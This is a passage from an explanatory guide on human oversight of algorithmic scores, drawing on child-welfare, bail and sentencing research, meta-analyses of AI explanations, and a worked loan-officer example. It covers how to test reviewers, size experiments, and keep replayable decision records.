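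The county's best-known result is a 2022 estimate that relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 points, compared with a gap of 9 points when staff used it to make decisions. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recalculated the gaps as 17.9 and 7.1 points in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, so the gap was still smaller with staff involved. However, the algorithm, which had been 4.5 points more accurate than the staff in the original analysis, was 2 points less accurate in the new one. The researchers no longer claim that either is more accurate.

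The difference between 20 and 9 is between a hypothetical system that decides alone and the staff, not a change over time. On the corrected data, the gap in the staff's decisions was 7.8 points before the county introduced the score and 7.1 afterwards. The staff avoided the algorithm's larger disparity, but the score did little to reduce their existing one.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Colorado that measured outcomes for 4,681 children whose families had been reported to one county. For about half the families, teams of about five social workers could look up a score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to investigate. The teams looked it up in at least 73% of cases. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the county investigated the same share of families as before.

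The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. The score summarised the family's history but did not include the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Grimon and Mills suggest that staff who had the score did not need to piece together that history, so they had more time to ask what had changed. This fits the teams' notes, in which staff mentioned family structure and changed circumstances more often when they had the score.

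The result needs to be replicated elsewhere. The combined measure of harm to children fell by only 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). The researchers had registered the measure's six components in advance, but not the method of combining them.

### Judges who overrule the score

Bail judges in Kentucky at first saw risk scores without advice. From June 2011, they also received recommendations to be lenient with defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off, according to *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023), a summary of the research. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that these recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%, on top of the effect of the scores themselves. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for mistakes, because they could point to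 the advice if a released defendant caused trouble.

But an earlier paper by Albright, which Lee and colleagues summarise, found that judges overrode the default to set harsher bail more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. The racial gap in detention therefore grew, partly because of these overrides and partly because of where people were arrested.

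Virginia's legislature introduced risk scores for sentencing, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable fall in imprisonment and no gain in public safety. Judges did respond to the scores, lengthening sentences for high-scoring defendants and shortening them for low-scoring ones. But they were often lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk, and they appeared to use the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same score.

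Both the leniency and the racial difference depart from the score, but only the racial difference is plainly a fault. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, but many people also consider them less to blame. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may have understood the score and been pursuing a different aim.

The first randomised trial in a courtroom tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when the judge had access to the tool, decisions matched its recommendations 70% of the time. Across 1,891 cases, access made no significant difference to how often the court wrongly released or wrongly restricted people. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial covered a single judge, so it provides little evidence about other courts. It also isn't clear that following the recommendations more often would have helped,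 because a related analysis found that the tool's recommendations alone would have been wrong more often than the judge's decisions alone, and would have imposed cash bail too often.

### When discretion helps

The social workers may have done better because they had extra information: they knew about the current allegation, which the score didn't take into account. But judges have extra information too, and most seem to use it badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that when judges overrode a bail algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

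Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were more cautious about aggravating circumstances and violent charges against an adult. The others tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly. Mara's loan officer could make the same mistake. The scorecard already takes off points for her short credit history, so an officer who also marks her down for having come from abroad is counting that history twice.

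Incentives probably matter as well. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little, so following the recommendations more often did not make the judges' decisions noticeably better.

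The social workers in Colorado also had to reach a unanimous decision as a team, while a judge usually decides alone. In a team, a colleague can ask why an address matters. Grimon and Mills found that the score reduced disparities more in larger teams, but staff did not join teams at random. None of these studies varied information, incentives and teamwork separately, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

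### Designing the loan officer's decision

The bank first has to decide when the officer sees the score. If she sees 560 before she opens the file, she may read the letter from Mara's former bank looking for reasons to refuse. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm after making their own preliminary decision. In Colorado, too, the team heard the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score. But the trial compared having a score with having none, so it can't show that the order helped.

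Making a first judgement before seeing the score takes time, and the officer may cling to it out of pride. Recording that judgement as "approve", "refuse" or "unsure" would still be worthwhile for files near the cut-off, because the bank could then see how often the score changed her mind. Without that record, the bank can't tell whether an officer agreed with the score or just deferred to it.

The form of the score matters too. Colorado's screen displayed both the 1–20 score and the probability of a child's removal from home within two years, but staff seem to have discussed only the score, which doesn't show how steeply the probability rises. A 15 meant a probability of 14% and a 20 meant 48%, so even a child with the highest score was slightly more likely to stay at home than to be removed. Bands such as "high risk" hide even more, and they make applicants with 579 and 581 points look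 very different. Mara's officer should see her 7.4% probability of default next to the limit of 3.8%.

Sometimes showing no score is better. Allegheny gave no score in 7.5% of cases because it had too little information. A bank could also withhold the score from a random sample of files for a few months, as the Colorado trial did, to find out whether its officers make better decisions with it.

Organisations that show reviewers a score must decide separately whether to recommend an action. The Minneapolis Fed describes arrangements ranging from no algorithmic information, to predictions alone, to predictions with recommendations, to binding rules. Kentucky's experience suggests that adding a recommendation can change decisions considerably even when staff already have the prediction. If the bank's screen shows "refuse", the officer takes a personal risk by approving Mara, so refusing her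 is the safe choice. Lenders may want that effect for applicants far below the cut-off. Between 560 and 600 points, where correcting a single entry can change the result, the bank would do better to show the risk without a recommendation.

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if Colorado had made investigation compulsory above a certain score, and concluded that the staff's own choices were probably fairer and better for children than such a rule. They had to simulate this because the county could not legally let the algorithm decide, but the result still weakens the case for forcing staff to follow the score.

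Many organisations ask staff to explain their decision only when they override the score, which makes agreeing quicker. Allegheny's rule was stricter because a supervisor had to approve overrides, yet staff still declined to investigate about a third of the cases labelled mandatory. The rule may still have discouraged some justified overrides. Green lists written reasons and supervisor approval among the measures that still need testing.

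The fairer rule is to ask for a reason either way. At two minutes a file, giving reasons for 1,000 applications a month would add 33 hours to the 167 that officers already spend on them. The bank can save most of that extra time by asking only for files near the cut-off and a random sample of the rest. The reason should name something the officer read, such as "letter confirms a car loan repaid in full". "Low score" is not enough, because the officer was supposed to check the score.

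She also needs enough time to read the letter. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. In Colorado, the score helped most in the more complex cases, including those where staff had expressed uncertainty. So the bank should vary the time it allows for each file, perhaps with less for clear cases and more for applicants like Mara, rather than giving every file the same ten minutes.

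Deciding when officers may override the score is harder. If most of the bank's officers override as badly as most of those judges, unlimited discretion will hurt applicants, but removing it would stop the few who override well. The bank could let any officer override based on a document that the model didn't use, and require a colleague's agreement for an override based on general impressions. This copies a little of what Colorado's teams did, with much less effort. The rule should apply equally to approving someone below the cut-off and refusing someone above it, or officers will learn that the bank welcomes overrides in only one direction.

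### The dispute over human oversight

Green thinks rules requiring human oversight do harm even when organisations follow them. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasised that staff have discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that research gives little support to any of these approaches. People follow wrong advice and reject good advice, and training only reduces the problem.

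His second objection is political. An agency can avoid defending a flawed score by saying that a person checks every case. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. Green argues that an agency should improve a score or stop using it if it wants staff to overrule the score regularly, or if the score leaves out something essential to the decision. He would require an agency to justify the system in writing, show evidence that its staff can oversee it, and win public approval before using it.

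The Colorado trial counts against part of this argument. The county's model left out the current allegation, which is essential information, because the state's servers did not hold the text and the developers could not add it. Under Green's rule, the county should have dropped the score, but children seem to have been safer when staff used it and supplied the missing information themselves. Some omissions are therefore a reason to put a person in charge of the decision rather than to drop the score.

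Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also reply that research on judges shows no sign of over-reliance, and that in Virginia the scores lost influence over time. This answers only half of the objection, because Green also argues that people override scores badly. The bail study, which found that most overrides were no better than random, supports him.

None of this evidence addresses his argument about responsibility. He argues that oversight rules let senior officials escape blame even if the oversight works, because the blame falls on the last person to handle the case. An organisation can reduce that danger by naming the people responsible for the target and the cut-off, but a law that requires only "a human in the loop" does not oblige it to name them.

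Green is right to put the burden of proof on the organisation, so a bank that relies on its officers to catch bad scores should show that they can, with its own score and under their normal workload. Grimon and Mills ran roughly the test he asks for, so their result supports his demand for evidence, even though it contradicts his pessimism about what such tests will show.

### Warning signs

A bank can look for trouble in its ordinary files without waiting for a formal trial:

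| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate near zero | Officers approve recommendations unread | Whether they catch errors planted in copies of old files |
| Written reasons repeat the reason codes | Officers copy from the screen | How many reasons name a document or a fact outside the score |
| Decisions within seconds | Too many files, or no interest in the letters | Whether officers opened the attachments |
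| Overrides nearly all in one direction | Officers get blamed for only one kind of mistake | Bonuses, complaints and managers' comments |
| Harsher overrides for one group | Prejudice, or counting a factor twice | Decisions on applicants with the same score |
| Officers differ widely | No shared idea of a good reason | Several officers' decisions on the same files |

No single override rate is right. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. Frequent agreement is a sensible warning sign, but an override rate is a poor target because an officer can meet it by overriding at random.

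The outcomes of the overrides are more informative. Suppose officers approve 200 applicants below the cut-off, whose scores imply an average default risk of 8%. If the officers have learned nothing useful from the files, and the scores are well calibrated for such applicants, about 16 will default. If only six do, the officers probably noticed something the scorecard doesn't capture, since chance alone would seldom produce fewer than nine defaults. If 30 default, the officers' instincts are costing the bank money and putting people into debt they can't repay.

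The bank has no repayment records for applicants whom officers refused against the recommendation. It could have a second officer review a random sample of those refusals, without seeing the first decision, and grant the loans that the second officer would approve.

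## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

The loan officer's screen could show, next to Mara's score of 560, that she lost 30 points on enquiries and 15 on account age compared with the average applicant. Designers often assume that such explanations improve decisions. The bank can test that assumption, but the result depends heavily on what it compares the explained score with.

### An explained score against a score alone

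Suppose the bank gives three groups of officers the same old files. Officers with no score decide 70% of them correctly, officers with a score 78%, and officers with a score and an explanation 79%. The score, which the bank already has, accounts for eight of the nine points gained, though the supplier could truthfully advertise that its explained scores raise accuracy by nine points. Before adding explanations, the bank needs to know whether the extra point from explanations is real and worth the time officers spend reading them.

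*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a research review, describes an experiment with nearly this pattern. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They got 82.5% right on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when they could also see which parts of each image had influenced the prediction. Chance could explain the last increase. The surgeons went through the three stages in that order, so seeing the scans again may have helped.

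The review rated only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 97 clinicians rated a type of explanation as easy to understand and trustworthy. Such ratings can help a designer, but they don't show that anyone made a better decision.

### How small a difference of 0.09 is

The best summary of the evidence comes from Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, where XAI stands for explainable AI. Haag combined 27 articles reporting experiments in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong:

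| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| The same, studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The effects are standardised mean differences, which let researchers combine experiments that used different tasks:

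d = (mean accuracy with explanations − mean accuracy without) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people in the same group differ from one another. For example, in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked people to make parole decisions with AI advice. The participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.6 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is about one percentage point, or one more correct decision in a hundred. An effect of 0.52 is about six points.

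If accuracy follows a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, an effect of 0.09 means that the person with the explanation does better about 52.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. With an effect of 0.52, it would be 64%.

An improvement of one percentage point in accuracy can still matter. On 1,000 applications a month, it would mean ten more correct decisions. If each explanation takes a minute to read, reading all 1,000 to get those ten would take about 17 hours.

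More seriously, the weakest studies reported the largest benefits. Haag marked studies down for faults such as unclear random assignment or dropping too many participants from the analysis. Without the four studies at high risk of bias, the effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The remaining studies don't show that explanations help, though they don't rule out a small benefit.

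No kind of explanation clearly did better than the others. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance.

Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the task and the design. That may be right, but the results fit at least as well with a benefit that is small nearly everywhere. When Haag removed five unusual results from the 68 comparisons between AI with and without explanations, the average effect stayed at about 0.1 and most of the variation disappeared. In an earlier analysis of nine articles, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions.

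### When the advice is wrong

Explanations could improve decisions only slightly on average but a lot in the cases that matter most. They might help the officer catch a wrong score, though she hardly needs them to accept a correct one.

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations improved the decisions of hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states in 2022 and early 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI models.

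Patient Safety Learning's study summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3% and that explanations did not reverse this loss. Ordinary predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4% compared with no AI, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician could in principle have recognised the fault from this and ignored the prediction. Because the clinicians had this information and did not benefit from it, a more faithful explanation would not have been enough.

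Explanations could even make decisions worse by persuading people to accept wrong advice. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested for this harm by asking 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their first answer after seeing the AI's, and about half of them also saw a feature attribution. The AI was wrong half the time, because the researchers had tampered with some of its inputs. On average, across the 12 cars, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one once and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

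Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations have opposing effects on whether people follow an AI's mistakes. The direct effect is that people who find the AI transparent are less likely to follow them. But these people also trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the result, and both are associated with following its mistakes more often.

This account of persuasion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but could not randomly assign people's trust or sense of transparency. Someone who already likes the AI may rate it highly on everything and also follow it more. The paper's correlations imply that people with explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches over the 12 cars than people without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

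Other experiments provide similar but inconclusive evidence. Daish and colleagues cite one in which people accepted AI advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but were no more accurate. If all the advice in a test is correct, this greater acceptance will look like an improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a gain from explanations, but the experiment used only cases in which the advice was correct. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired people's performance.

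### Why explanations help or fail

One promising theory is that an explanation helps when it makes the score easy to check. If the screen shows "missed payment on 3 March", the officer can check Mara's bank statement within a minute and find out if that is a mistake. If it shows "account age: −15", the explanation may also be faithful, and she learns how the scorecard treated Mara, but it doesn't help her find a mistake because she would need the records of thousands of borrowers to judge whether 15 points is the right deduction.

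This would explain why so many feature attributions add little, because checking them takes more work than deciding without them. It also fits what happened at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff who caught wrong scores could open the records that the software had misread. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had a harder task, because they had to recognise that a highlighted area of an X-ray was irrelevant to the diagnosis and then work out how much to distrust the prediction.

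People can also learn over time how reliable a score is if someone tells them the right answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 experiments and found that only ten gave participants such feedback in any condition. People using AI with explanations and feedback did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two working alone, but those who got explanations without feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse.

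These figures aren't comparable to Haag's 0.09, because Haag compared people who had explanations with people who had the same AI without them. The result with feedback is also uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments randomly varied the feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that only new experiments can establish the cause.

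Mara's loan officer waits up to two years for feedback, but the bank could let the officer practise on old files and see the answers. Cau and Spano (2025) used a small version of this approach in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*. Their 288 participants practised on eight loan applications, seeing the right answer after each, then judged eight more without seeing the answers. One group had no AI, and another saw only the AI's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. The other four groups also saw similar cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals.

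No group was significantly more accurate than another. Cau and Spano write in their abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but that result (p = 0.015) did not meet the threshold of 0.01 they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand. Eight practice files may be too few to learn from.

Haag prefers a broader theory called cognitive fit, which holds that people do better when information comes in the form their task requires. A counterfactual, for example, may suit Mara better than the officer, who has to decide whether 560 is right. Haag cites an experiment on medical images in which explanations of why the AI gave its answer took less effort than more complicated kinds and were associated with better performance. In an investment task, however, explanations of the same type sometimes made performance worse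 by changing which information people attended to. The theory can account for both results after the fact, but it doesn't help the bank much in choosing a screen beforehand, so the bank still has to run a test.

If officers use explanations as a substitute for thinking, recording their first judgement before they see the score may help, though it takes extra time. Cau and Spano report that earlier research found potential gains from this, including less reliance on wrong advice. But according to several studies, some of the gains may come from people agreeing more with the AI, including when it is wrong. Matschak and colleagues recommend recording a first judgement before showing the explanation, but their own participants gave first answers and still abandoned correct ones.

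### Benefits that accuracy doesn't measure

A defender of explanations can accept all these results and still argue that, besides improving accuracy, explanations might make decisions fairer, help people find faults in the model, or let the scored person challenge the result.

Daish and colleagues tested the effect of fairness information by asking 48 laypeople to grant or refuse parole to candidates based on American criminal records. Each person made eight decisions alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with advice and a chart showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group. The AI was simulated. Its advice was right half the time, and the charts contained random numbers. Participants' accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. They agreed with the AI slightly less often when they saw the charts (56.6% against 58.9%), but the difference was not significant.

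The gap between each person's accuracy on Black and white candidates shrank from 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with the charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but luck alone would produce much the same pattern. Someone with no bias who judges four Black and four white candidates might easily get three of one group right and two of the other, a gap of 25 points. At 60% accuracy, an unbiased person's average gap would fall from about 27 points over eight decisions to 19 over 16 and 14 over 32.

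The researchers say a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant problem with the different numbers of decisions. But their results are so close to what chance would produce that someone should repeat the experiment with equal numbers of decisions before a court or a bank relies on them. The charts were also hard to use. Even after a short introductory video, participants correctly identified the amount of bias only 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

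There are better examples of explanations exposing faults in models. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* opens with the asthma error in the pneumonia model described earlier. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* describes an image model that was meant to tell huskies from wolves but used the snowy background, and an X-ray model that relied on spurious patterns instead of signs of pneumonia. Measuring accuracy on similar data would not have revealed such faults.

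Developers and auditors are well placed to use this kind of evidence because they can compare hundreds of explanations, notice that snow keeps appearing, and test the model on pictures without it. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had a similar clue but saw one patient at a time. The case for using explanations to find faults is therefore much stronger for people who examine the whole model than for reviewers. But it rests mainly on striking examples, which don't show how often developers would find the same faults by other means.

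The experiments on reviewers also do not affect Mara's own reasons for wanting an explanation. In many places she has a legal right to one whether or not it helps the officer, and she may recognise a wrong entry that nobody at the bank would question. But the bank can include the explanation in her letter and give it to its validators without showing it on the officer's screen. It can test separately, with its own staff, whether the officer should see it too.

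### Designing the bank's own test

The test should use the bank's own officers and the kind of files they normally see. Two experiments on payment fraud offer a useful model. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested fraud analysts using a real fraud-prevention system, where they could see transaction data, a risk score and an explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) tested the same analysts again with a design meant to be closer to their real work. It used transactions with scores between 500 and 617, because the system automatically approved safer transactions and declined riskier ones.

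The bank should likewise choose files near its cut-off of 580. It also needs a way to mark decisions as right or wrong, and repayment is a poor one. About 93 of every 100 borrowers with Mara's score would repay, so an officer who approved all of them would be marked right most of the time, even though the bank would lose money on those loans overall.

Planting mistakes with a known correction works better. The tester can take an old file that scores 600, add another customer's missed payments, and let the system produce a new score of 550 and a matching explanation. The correct bank statement stays among the attachments, and the officer is right if she approves the loan. Other files should contain mistakes that make the score too high, or officers will learn that doubting a score always means approving.

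Some scores should be wrong for reasons that no data check would reveal, such as a long and clean credit history abroad. The right answer for these files is a matter of judgement, so a few experienced colleagues who won't take part in the test should decide them first. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, intensive-care doctors received safe and unsafe AI advice in a simulation. Other doctors had reached 93% agreement in a trial run on which advice was safe. If the colleagues at the bank can't agree on a file, the tester should leave it out.

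Each officer then judges half the files with the score alone and half with the score and explanation. The tester swaps the halves for other officers, so that every file appears equally often in both forms. Otherwise, one group might get easier files. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used a related design, in which every intensive-care doctor worked on some patients with explanations and on others without.

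The bank can also include nonsensical explanations in a few test files. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the factors and their contributions in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If the bank's officers follow a score just as often when its explanation is nonsense, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. The bank should tell officers beforehand that some test files contain errors, explain the shuffled files afterwards, and never use test decisions for real applicants.

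The tester must analyse right and wrong scores separately. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Score alone | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions when the score is right | 85% | 91% |
| Right decisions when the score is wrong | 50% | 38% |
| All right decisions, if half the scores are wrong | 67.5% | 64.5% |
| All right decisions, if one score in ten is wrong | 81.5% | 85.7% |
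| Minutes per file | 10 | 12 |

Officers followed the score more often when they saw explanations, whether or not the score was right. This lowers their overall accuracy in a test where half the scores are wrong, but raises it by four points in daily work, where perhaps one score in ten is wrong. Overall accuracy therefore depends on how many wrong scores the tester included, and it can rise even as officers get worse at catching bad scores, which is the job the bank gave them.

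If the bank could improve accuracy only by making officers agree with the score, it might as well let the score decide clear cases and save the officers' time. In this example, the bank should take the explanation off the officer's first screen, or replace it with one that points to documents she can check. The extra two minutes per file would add a fifth to the officers' workload. The tester should record whether officers spent that time opening the bank statement or only reading the explanation.

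### How many people a test needs

If each person sees only one version of the screen, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For Haag's effect of 0.09, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.0081, or about 1,940 people per group and nearly 3,900 in total. Detecting an effect of 0.52 would take only about 58 per group.

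Hardly any organisation has 3,900 reviewers, and few experiments have close to that many participants. Cau and Spano had 48 people per group, enough to detect effects of about 0.57 or more in a simple comparison of two groups. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with physicians, had 23 to 30 per group, enough to detect effects of roughly 0.8. Experiments this small that find no benefit from explanations can't rule out a benefit of the size Haag found.

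The bank can measure each officer's accuracy more precisely by giving her more files, because good and bad luck average out. In the parole experiment, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 15.8 points over eight decisions, 11.6 over 16 and 9.6 over 32. A gain of one point is therefore easier to detect when each person makes more decisions. Having every officer use both versions of the screen also helps, because the comparison then doesn't depend on which group happened to get the better officers.

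A small organisation should also look for a larger effect. It can't measure a one-point gain in accuracy, but it can find out whether explanations make a big difference to how many wrong scores officers catch. Suppose the bank has 20 officers, each of whom judges 20 files with explanations and 20 without, and five in each set have a wrong score. That gives 100 decisions about wrong scores for each version of the screen. If officers catch 50% of them without explanations, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 69%:

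7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.69 × 0.31) ÷ 0.19² ≈ 101 decisions per version

This is a rough guide, because it treats every decision as independent although the same officers and files appear repeatedly. At ten minutes a file, the test would take 133 hours of staff time. Officers who see a wrong score in one of every four files will probably be more alert than usual, so they are likely to catch a larger share of wrong scores than in daily work. Spreading the files over several weeks would make the test more realistic.

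A bank with only five officers can't do even this. It could run a joint test with other banks that use the same software, or ask the supplier for results reported separately for right and wrong scores. It can also watch each officer work through ten files while thinking aloud. Five people are too few to establish an average, but if four of them read "account age: −15" as a 15% higher risk, the bank has learned enough to redesign the screen.

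If the test finds no clear difference, the bank still has to choose what to show officers. It could put the explanation one click away for those who want it, and use the first screen to show which documents confirm or contradict the entries that lowered the score.

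## Keeping records and answering challenges

Suppose the bank refuses Mara a loan in January, and in May she writes that the missed payment in her file belongs to somebody else. By then the bank has refitted its scorecard, the credit agency has updated her file, and the loan officer has handled hundreds of other applications. Unless the bank kept a record of what it knew and did in January, it can only guess whether the mistake led to the refusal.

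### What to keep

A decision record holds everything that someone would need to rebuild one decision. In January the bank was still using the first version of its scorecard, on which one missed payment cost 20 points, so Mara's record might look like this:

| Entry | Mara's record |
|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | Missed payment on 3 March 2025, one enquiry, no existing loans; credit agency's file of 12 January 2026 |
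| Missing values | Agency had no age for the oldest account; screen showed a range of 545 to 600; officer entered "November 2023" from a bank statement |
| Versions | Scorecard version 1; cut-off 580 |
| Score | 180 + 110 + 90 + 180 = 560; default risk 7.4% |
| Explanation | Against the average applicant's 580: account age −15, payment history −10, enquiries −5, existing loans +10 |
| What the officer saw | Score, risk, explanation and bank statement; she did not open the letter from Mara's former bank |
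| What the officer did | Marked the file "unsure" before seeing the score, then refused the loan |
| Officer's reasons | "Short history and a recent missed payment" |
| Letter to Mara | Copy of the letter as sent |
| Later corrections | None so far |

The bank should store the original explanation, because software that regenerates it in May might use a different baseline and order the factors differently. It should also log which documents the officer opened. Without that entry, a colleague would see the former bank's letter among the attachments and assume the officer had read it.

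Nobody should be able to edit a record once it has been saved. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the bank adds a dated correction and leaves the old value in place. It can also compute a short digital fingerprint of each record and store the fingerprint elsewhere, so that an auditor can detect later changes.

Audits depend on records of how decisions were made. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a reply by the Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER to a Financial Stability Board consultation, warns that a bank may struggle to reconstruct how it reached a decision, and who was responsible, even when its model works well and complies with the rules. The association gives no figures on how often this happens, but a bank can check how often it happens with its own decisions.

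### The replay test

To test its records, the bank asks someone who did not build the scorecard to draw 200 past decisions at random, plus some from the days around each version change. She works on a computer with no connection to live customer files, so the software cannot fetch today's data unnoticed. She reruns each case with the stored inputs and versions, then compares the new score and explanation with the stored ones.

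Suppose 188 of the 200 random cases give exactly the same score, and 171 of those also give the same explanation. The bank can then reproduce 94% of the scores but only about 86% of the scores with their explanations. Allowing for chance, somewhere between 3% and 10% of all its scores would fail to replay. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because a sample of 200 would miss a failure rate of 1.5% about one time in twenty:

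(1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the score comes out as 559 instead of 560, the tester should count that as a failure. One point may not matter to Mara, but it means something has changed, and the same change could move another applicant's score by 20 points.

Failures often happen because the bank kept a link to the customer's file instead of a copy. If it reran Mara's case in May on live data, her missed payment would be more than a year old and would no longer count, so she would score 580 and pass. A clerk might tell her she had passed without discovering that the entry was wrong.

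A supplier can also change its model without telling anyone. The bank can use the contract to require the supplier to announce changes and keep old versions available, but it should also check for changes itself. One cheap way is to score the same 50 invented applicants every night. If a score changes and the supplier hasn't announced an update, the bank can ask the supplier why.

If the score matches but the explanation doesn't, the software has probably drawn a new sample of past customers for comparison. Storing the sample and the random seed usually solves this.

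A language model's grades are harder to reproduce, because they can vary between runs and the supplier may have retired the model. Always taking the most likely grade reduces the variation, but rounding differences on the supplier's computers can still change the grade in a close case. The bank therefore has to store the grade, the quoted passages, the full instruction and the model's version when it makes the decision. A tester who reruns the model later can only check whether the stored grade was typical. If 18 of 20 reruns give Mara's letter a 4 and the record contains a 2, the bank has found an unreliable grade, even though it can't reproduce the 2.

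A replay can exactly reproduce a wrong decision. Mara's stored inputs include somebody else's missed payment, so every replay will give her a score of 560. The bank can use the replay test to check whether its records are complete, but it needs other evidence to find out whether they are accurate.

### Records and deletion

Under the GDPR, organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it, and people can often demand its deletion. The regulation makes exceptions for data an organisation needs to meet a legal duty or deal with legal claims. The bank can therefore justify keeping Mara's record while she could still bring a claim, but not forever in case an auditor asks for it.

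A sensible compromise is for the bank to move each record to a store that lending and marketing staff can't open, then delete it after a set expiry date. The records of the 50 invented applicants contain no personal data, so the bank can keep them and go on using them to test old versions of the scorecard.

Mara has a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but if the bank overwrites the missed payment in her decision record, it destroys the evidence of its own mistake. The bank should correct the file that lenders use, and keep the entry in the decision record but mark it as wrong.

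### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Suppliers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks must keep these logs with the documents that EU financial law already requires. Suppliers must keep their technical documentation for ten years after putting a system on the market. These duties, like most of the act's high-risk obligations, will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027.

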